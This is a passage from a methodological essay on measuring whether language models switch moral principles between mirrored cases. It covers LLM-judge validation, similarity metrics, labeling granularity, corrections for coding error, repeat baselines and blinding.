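The length of a set is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. The result runs from 0 to 1 when scores can't be negative. The average was 0.859, which the paper describes as moderate agreement and treats as validation of the judge's scores.

This figure is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose the judge gives a step 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 points. The table shows how three people would compare.

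| Person's scores | Same leading theory as the judge? | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | No leader | 0.90 |
| 25, 35, 20, 12, 8 | No | 0.96 |
| 70, 30, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | 0.85 |

A person who gave every theory 20 points without reading the step would score above the reported average of 0.859. The person who disagrees with the judge about the leading theory gets the highest score, and the one who agrees gets the lowest. The count of switches depends entirely on which theory leads, but the reported average could occur whether agreement about that is good or poor. The researchers could have reported how often the person and the judge chose the same leading theory, and how often two people did.

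In the second task, the assistants saw two consecutive steps and decided whether the change of theory between them was logically justified. They said yes in 94.4% of 90 judgments. But the form named the leading theory at each step, so their answers don't show that they would have noticed the change themselves.

The judge had also assessed whether the switches made sense, and it reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the people. The paper reports the judge's average score for justified transitions as 0.185 to 0.191 out of 1, depending on the model. Most of that average comes from the 16 to 18% of answers that had no switches and automatically received a score of 1. For answers that did switch, the judge's average must have been only about 0.01 to 0.03.

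In the third task, the assistants rated the coherence of whole answers from 0 to 100. Their average ratings were 81.2 for answers with one leading theory, 81.3 for those that switched and 81.2 for those that switched at every transition. They had instructions to give lower ratings for switches, but only 23 of the 90 ratings fell within the recommended range for the number of switches. The form did not show the leading theory at each step, so the assistants had to spot the switches in the text. Huang, Kwak and An say that readers may not notice the switches, or that the rating task may have been too crude to detect a difference. The second explanation is plausible, since 35 of the 90 ratings were exactly 80.

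### A circular correlation

The judge's own coherence ratings match the paper's measure of consistency almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.961 over 113 answers. That measure is the average of three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- the share of steps led by the answer's most common leading theory
- 1 minus the share of transitions with a switch
- 1 minus the entropy of the points, as a share of its maximum

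All three come from the points that the judge assigned. When the same judge rated coherence, it was given the leading theory at each step and told to score answers that kept one theory from 80 to 100 and answers that switched from 20 to 50. It was therefore applying nearly the same rule to the same labels. The researchers say that this is not independent validation and shows only that the judge applied the scheme consistently.

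The separate correlations support their reading. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.958 with the share of steps led by the most common theory and at 0.931 with the switch-based measure, both of which the judge could work out from the labels it was given. The ratings correlated at only 0.436 with the entropy-based measure, which the judge was not given.

An earlier version of the paper reported an overall correlation of 0.715. The researchers had matched some ratings to the wrong answers, and correcting this raised the figure. The higher figure is no better as evidence of whether readers would find the answers coherent.

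Researchers could run a more useful test by showing people two consecutive steps without labels and asking whether the main reason had changed. Half of the pairs could be switches where the main reason leads by at least 15 points both before and after the switch, and the rest could be near-ties and pairs without a switch. If people noticed the clear switches but not the near-ties, researchers would know how large a lead to require before counting a switch.

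## Deciding whether the principle changed between two cases

Two steps of one answer concern the same case, so readers can just ask whether the main reason changed. Answers to mirrored cases come from separate conversations and may reach opposite verdicts, so a researcher comparing them needs a rule for when two principles count as the same. Different rules can give opposite results for the same texts.

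### The university talk at three levels of detail

The table shows the three answers about the controversial talk coded by ethical theory, by political value and by a full statement of the principle.

| Level | A (go ahead) | B (cancel) | C (go ahead) | Matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Consequentialism | Consequentialism | Deontology | A and B |
| Political value | Free expression | Prevent harm | Free expression | A and C |
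| Full statement | Allow what helps people find the truth | Stop speech that gets people hurt | Respect students' right to hear speakers they invite | None |

Coarse labels can miss a switch in principle or record one that didn't happen. Suppose a model writes A whenever the speaker belongs to one party and B whenever the speaker belongs to the other. The model protects speech for one party and restricts it for the other, but theory labels show no switch in any pair because both answers cite outcomes. If the model writes A and C instead, it defends free expression both times, but theory labels show a switch in every pair. Whether the principle changed also depends on the research question. For a researcher who wants to know whether models reason from outcomes, the difference between A and C is real, and labels based on political values miss it.

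Comparing full statements avoids merging different principles, but it counts nearly every pair of cases as a switch. If the model wrote "argument brings out the truth" in one case and "open debate helps people find out what is true" in the other, a strict comparison would count two principles.

The level of detail also changes how many switches we should expect by chance. If a model picked its principles without regard to the case, the expected share of pairs with different labels would be:

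chance rate = 1 − sum of the squared label shares

If the labels for two cases were independent, they would differ 50% of the time with two equally common labels and 90% of the time with ten. An apparent-switch rate of 45% is therefore close to chance under a two-label scheme but half the chance rate under a ten-label scheme.

A broad scheme, such as Kohlberg's six stages, can miss differences between cases. In a comparison by Kasat and colleagues, the models' reasons all fell in the two highest stages. Yet nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all followed it in a dilemma about a doctor. Someone comparing stages would find few changes between cases, even if the reasons for breaking a promise had little in common with the reasons for stealing food.

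Researchers also have to decide what counts as citing a principle. *OMIT the Action* (2026) examines 174 reasoning texts from models whose answers stayed biased towards inaction. Of these, 29.9% named an ethical theory or a standard principle of medical ethics. The share rises to 44.8% if broader talk of duties and obligations also counts, so about 26 texts cite a principle only under the broader definition. If one of them belonged to a mirrored pair, the model might appear to reason from principle in only one of the two cases.

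### Matching labels

The simplest rule is to count the principle as unchanged if both texts have the same label. Texts with several labels need a more specific rule. For example, if one text cites free expression and truth, and the other cites free expression and harm, they match if one shared label is enough, but not if the lists must be identical. If only the main label counts, the result may depend on a near-tie between two labels in one text. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results.

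A hierarchy lets a researcher match principles at several levels, provided that each narrow label belongs to exactly one broader label. The labels in the talk example don't meet this condition, because "free expression" contains one consequentialist text and one deontological text. A researcher could put political values at the top and split free expression into "for its results" and "as a right". A and C would then match at the top level and differ below it. If theories were at the top instead, A and C would already differ at the top level.

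Once the hierarchy is fixed, the coder records the narrowest level at which two texts match. In 100 pairs, for example, 10 might differ in political value, 35 in the theory behind it and 80 in the full statement. The model then usually kept the same value and changed the argument for it, which a single switch rate would not reveal. The switch rate can only rise or stay the same as the labels get narrower, because texts that differ at a broad level also differ at every narrower level.

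Comparing totals can't replace comparing pairs, because each principle's overall share can stay the same even when the principle differs in every pair. Farid and colleagues concluded that models' reasoning largely converged across languages even where the judgments differed, but they based that conclusion on each theory's overall share in each language.

### Text similarity

Researchers can avoid labels by having a program measure how similar two texts are. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) did this in *SaGE* with reworded moral questions. A model wrote five paraphrases of each of 10,000 questions from the *Moral Integrity Corpus*, and eleven models answered them. For each answer, a language model wrote the rule of thumb that the answer seemed to follow. A program then converted the rules into lists of numbers and compared them, giving a question a higher score if its rules were more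 alike.

In a check on 500 examples, people judged whether two answers meant the same thing. Their agreement was very high (alpha = 0.868), far above most figures for moral foundations, which suggests that people find it easier to compare two texts than to name their principles. However, they were comparing whole answers, including the verdicts. The program's scores had a correlation of only 0.592 with their judgments, so the scores explain about a third of the variation in those judgments. The scores may be good enough to rank models, but they are weak evidence about a single pair.

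The program may also compare principles that were never in the answers. In one example from the instructions for writing rules, the question is when it is worth fighting a losing battle. The answer is only that it is never worth it, but the rule is that cowardice saves people from fights they can't win, a reason the answer doesn't include.

The average similarity between the rules a model cites doesn't show whether it switched rules. Five rules form ten pairs. If four rules are nearly identical (0.9) and the fifth is unlike the rest (0.3), six pairs score 0.9 and four score 0.3, for an average of 0.66. Five rules that all differ slightly from one another could have the same average with no clear outlier.

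Similar texts can also support opposite conclusions. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), a study of factual questions, models reversed their answer to the same question in 71 cases. The two reasoning texts had an average similarity of 0.784, 5.6 times that of texts about different questions. Much of this similarity probably comes from the shared topic, since two texts about the same person will repeat the same names. As with clustering, opposing principles can look alike. For example, "merit matters more than equality" and "equality matters more than merit" contain exactly the same words. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between two texts that discuss the same case but that people have judged to rest on different principles.

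### Asking whether one principle covers both texts

A coder can also read the two texts together and decide whether one principle covers both. Arcuschin and colleagues ran the closest large test of this, although their questions were factual. They labeled pairs "switching arguments" when, as in the Ajay River pair, the model changed its standard of comparison to keep the same answer. Two of them classified 227 contradictory pairs by hand, and a language-model judge later classified the same pairs.

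The judge did poorly, with a kappa of about 0.21 against the researchers, a precision of 0.317 and a recall of 0.591. It tended to treat a change of wording or emphasis as a new argument, and it underweighted deeper changes, such as moving from exact coordinates to a rough rule about regions. By contrast, a judge in the same study that only had to classify whether a text supported yes or no had a kappa of 0.994 with a human coder.

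These errors make the study's figures for switching uncertain. Across eight models, the judge found switched arguments in a median of 45% of the contradictory pairs. If its precision and recall were the same for all of these pairs, we could estimate the true share:

true share = reported share × precision / recall = 0.45 × 0.317 / 0.591 = 0.24

Multiplying by precision removes the false reports, and dividing by recall adds the cases the judge missed. The result is a rough estimate, little more than half the reported figure.

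A model can also look consistent because its justifications are vague. Phan and colleagues found that a model could score well on their comparison of rhetoric by being equally cautious about everything, so they added a separate score for helpfulness. Similarly, a model that always wrote "we must balance all the considerations" would never appear to switch principles. Coders need a label for texts whose principle is too vague to compare.

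At the other extreme, *Incoherent by Design?* used formal logic. Three models answered questions about four scenarios, each worded in three ways that hinted at the same ethical theory. Language-model agents and people translated the answers into logical statements and checked each pair for conflicts. The highest conflict rate was 78%, or seven of nine pairs, in the scenario about lying to a mother with dementia. Across all four scenarios with deontological wording, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted.

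Such a fine comparison can classify compatible answers as conflicting. In one of the published conflicts, whether the lie was right depended on motives and consequences in one answer, and on weighing honesty against unnecessary harm and long-term consequences in the other. The paper counts this as a conflict because the conditions are not identical, but one principle could easily cover both answers.

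A better test is to write out the principle with its conditions and see which verdicts it gives:

1. State the principle in each text, including when it applies and what can override it.
2. Apply each text's principle to the other case.
3. If this gives the wrong verdict, look for one principle that the wording of both texts supports and that gives both verdicts.
4. Reject that principle if it relies on the feature that should not matter, or if it is vague enough to allow any verdict.

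A coder might propose "let talks go ahead unless they are likely to get people hurt" as a principle that would seem to cover both A and B. But mirrored cases describe the same risk of injury, so this principle gives the same verdict for both speakers. The cases differ only in the speaker's party, and nobody would defend a principle that mentions it, so the coder should record a switch. If one case had described violence at the speaker's previous events, the same principle would have given both verdicts.

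A and C are harder to separate because they reach the same verdict, which many principles would support. A third case can help, such as one where the university's management invited the speaker and no student asked for the talk. A's reason would still apply, but C's wouldn't. A researcher could put this case to the model several times and see whether it still defends the talk, though a model that accepts both principles would defend it too.

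### False switches from coding errors

Even a good rule produces false switches if the labels contain errors. Suppose there are two labels, and a coder labels each text correctly with probability *a*, making errors independently. A pair with an unchanged principle looks switched if the coder gets exactly one of its texts wrong:

false-switch rate = 2*a*(1 − *a*)

At 85% accuracy this is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 25.5%. A pair whose principle did change looks switched if the coder gets both texts right or both wrong, because two errors merely exchange the labels. The probability of this is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%. The observed rate combines the two kinds of pair:

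observed rate = 0.745 × true rate + 0.255 × (1 − true rate)

Writing *f* for the false-switch rate, we can solve for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

An observed rate of 40% gives a corrected rate of (0.40 − 0.255) / 0.49, or about 30%. This calculation is the Rogan–Gladen correction applied to pairs, with sensitivity and specificity both equal to 0.745. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general version in the same way.

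The table shows what an observed rate of 40% would mean at other levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy per text | Unchanged pairs that look switched | True rate if 40% look switched |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 38% |
| 90% | 18% | 34% |
| 85% | 25.5% | 30% |
| 80% | 32% | 22% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 10% |

The correction also magnifies errors more for pairs than for single texts. At 85% accuracy, it divides by 0.70 for single texts and by 0.70², or 0.49, for pairs. An error of 2 points in the observed rate for pairs therefore becomes an error of about 4 points in the corrected rate, or 8 points at 75% accuracy.

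A corrected rate still doesn't identify the pairs that switched. If 300 of 1,000 pairs changed, a coder with 85% accuracy would flag about 224 of them, along with about 178 of the 700 unchanged pairs, so only 56% of the flagged pairs would be real switches. With two labels, coding errors also pull the observed rate towards 50%, so a true rate above 50% will look too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a similar pattern for single answers.

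Using more labels usually produces more false switches, because coders find fine distinctions harder. If coders chose among ten labels with 70% accuracy and their errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels, they would record a switch in half of the pairs where the principle stayed the same.

Errors are often not independent, however. A judge that mislabels merit as gratitude in one text may do the same in its partner, and the two wrong labels will match. If the errors within a pair have a correlation of 0.5, the false-switch rate at 85% accuracy falls from 25.5% to about 12.8%. An observed rate of 40% then implies a true rate of about 37%, so the formula for independent errors would overcorrect.

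Errors that depend on the case are a bigger problem. If a judge misread appeals to rights as appeals to outcomes in 30% of the texts about one party and never in texts about the other, a model that always appealed to rights would seem to switch principles in 30% of pairs, always in the same direction, as a biased model would. Correcting the results with error rates measured on both parties' texts together would not fix this, just as shared error rates did not fix the comparison between models that Fiedler examined.

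The safest approach is to have people classify a sample of whole pairs as "same" or "different" and to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for pairs. These rates reflect any correlation between the judge's errors. The sample should contain enough pairs in each direction to show whether the judge misreads one party more often.

### Baselines from repeats and paraphrases

Models also vary when the case stays the same. For example, their self-labels often differ between identical requests. Researchers therefore need to know how often the principle appears to change between repeated answers to one case, and between answers to paraphrases of it. They should code these answers the same way as the mirrored cases.

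*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* shows why such baselines matter, although it compares verdicts rather than principles. Four models judged 2,939 personal dilemmas from Reddit. Small edits, such as different weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, but 4 to 13% changed when the models judged the same text again, so the edits may not have caused the changes. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, well above that baseline. Two structured versions of the instructions produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, so the instructions have to stay fixed across repeats, paraphrases and mirrored cases.

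A baseline built only from repeats of the same question can be too low. Bonagiri and colleagues asked a model 500 questions at several temperatures, repeating each question five times in identical words and also asking it in five different wordings. Lower temperatures made the answers to identical questions more consistent but hardly affected the answers to paraphrases. A researcher who used only low-temperature repeats could therefore mistake an ordinary effect of wording for an effect of the speaker's party. *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024), which presents an earlier version of the method, uses the similarity of the paraphrased questions as a baseline. That checks whether the questions stayed alike but doesn't measure how much answers vary when the question is unchanged.

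With several answers per case, we can compare differences across cases with differences within them. Suppose a model answers ten times about each party's speaker:

| Speaker's party | Free expression | Prevent harm | Pairs of answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party | 9 | 1 | 9 of 45 (20%) |
| Second party | 4 | 6 | 24 of 45 (53%) |

Pairing each answer about one party with each answer about the other gives 100 pairs, of which 9 × 6 + 1 × 4, or 58, differ. Among pairs of answers about the same party, an average of 37% differ. The 21-point gap is better evidence of a switch than the full 58%, because the 37% baseline already includes the model's variation and most of the coder's mistakes.

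A single answer per case can easily mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to one version of the Ajay River question in 198 of 200 runs and to the reverse in 126 of 200. One answer to each would have shown the contradiction, a no to both, about 62% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore collected ten answers to each question and counted a pair only if the accuracy of the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points. When they collected many more answers from eight of the models, an average of 76% of the counted pairs still met their criteria.

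*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* has most of what a study of principle switches would need. It includes self-labels, repeated requests, ten pairs of paraphrases, and ten sets of cases that vary only the people's characteristics. But it compares the paraphrases and the varied cases only by verdict. Each model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the ten paraphrase pairs. The responses are public, so other researchers could also compare the self-labels.

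### Hiding the party and checking the facts

Knowing the speaker's party or the verdict can bias both human coders and model judges. Besides replacing party names with neutral ones, researchers can remove the sentence that gives the verdict and shuffle the texts so that the two in a pair don't appear together. This won't always work, because the remaining text can still reveal the verdict or the party. "Inflammatory speech gets people hurt" reveals the verdict even without the word "cancel", and hiding the subject of a critique of Islam would mean removing most of its content. Researchers can check how well the party is hidden by asking coders to guess it. If there are two parties and coders are right about half the time, it is well hidden.

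Coders who compare two texts directly know they are looking for a difference. The researchers who classified the 227 contradictory pairs also saw the correct answers and how often the model had given them. A useful precaution is to mix in pairs of repeated answers to a single case without telling the coders which pairs these are. If the coders report many switches in those pairs, they are probably reporting too many in the others.

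The two cases must also differ only in the feature under study. In their trolley story, Uhlmann and colleagues changed both the victim's name and the orchestra that his death would save. They therefore ran another experiment, with 176 people, in which they changed only the name of a dying man who could be thrown off an overcrowded lifeboat. Liberals again accepted the sacrifice more readily when the victim was named Chip than when he was named Tyrone. When the researchers asked some participants to guess the victim's race, 79% of those who read about Chip guessed that he was white, but only 64% of those who read about Tyrone guessed that he was Black. A mirrored case can also fail if the reader doesn't notice the intended difference.

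Reworded questions need the same check. *Incoherent by Design?* reports a conflict between two utilitarian answers about library funding. Under one answer, the library had a duty to fund small branches, while under the other it could favour busy ones. But the two questions described different consequences, and a consistent utilitarian should respond to that difference. In one, the gain to small rural branches outweighed convenience for city users, while in the other, equal funding would reduce total library use.

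Checking for such problems can change the results considerably. After Arcuschin and colleagues removed ambiguous questions over five rounds of inspection, contradiction rates across models fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. A second person, who had not seen the models' answers or the first person's labels, estimated that 1.5% of the remaining pairs were ambiguous. In the Reddit study, two people checked 100 edited dilemmas and found that all kept the original moral conflict.

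Even when the questions match, a model may add facts. For example, it may cancel one party's talk "because the last event ended in a fight" when neither case mentioned a fight. It may be applying the same principle to an invented fact, which could still be rationalisation but isn't a principle switch. Coders should list the facts each text relies on and compare them separately from the principles. In the study of factual questions, the judge found changed facts without a switched argument in a median of 52% of contradictory pairs, and a switched argument without changed facts in 18%.

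### Citing a second valid principle

A person can consistently accept several principles and cite whichever one helps settle the case. Samway and colleagues found that models cited duties more often when the two groups in the car's path were equal in size, and outcomes more often when one group was larger. A single rule, to save more people if possible and otherwise treat everyone equally, could produce both patterns. The number of lives is a relevant fact, so citing a different principle when that number changes is not a sign of bias.

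In mirrored cases no relevant fact has changed, but a second principle still doesn't prove inconsistency. The verdict matters too:

| | Same verdict | Different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Same principle | Consistent | The model applied the principle unevenly or assumed different facts |
| Different principles | Both principles may support the verdict | A switch that needs a relevant difference to justify it |

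A model that writes A about one party's speaker and C about the other's may accept both reasons in both cases but mention only one each time because its answers are short. Arcuschin and colleagues make a similar point about subjective questions, where several arguments may be valid. A researcher can ask the model whether the reason it omitted also applies. If the model replies that students' right to hear their speaker counts for one party but not for the other, and cannot point to a relevant difference, it has contradicted itself. If it agrees that the reason applies to both, its agreement is weaker evidence of consistency, because it may just be accepting the researcher's suggestion.

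The direction of the changes helps distinguish bias from harmless variation. If a model alternates between two valid principles without regard to party, about half of the apparent switches should go each way. Suppose that 100 pairs have different labels. In 80 of them, the model cites students' rights for the first party's speaker and open debate for the second's, and in the other 20 it does the reverse. Each answer may be defensible, and the verdict may be the same throughout, but a split this uneven would be very unlikely if party made no difference. Independent coding errors would not produce it either, provided the judge is equally accurate for both parties.
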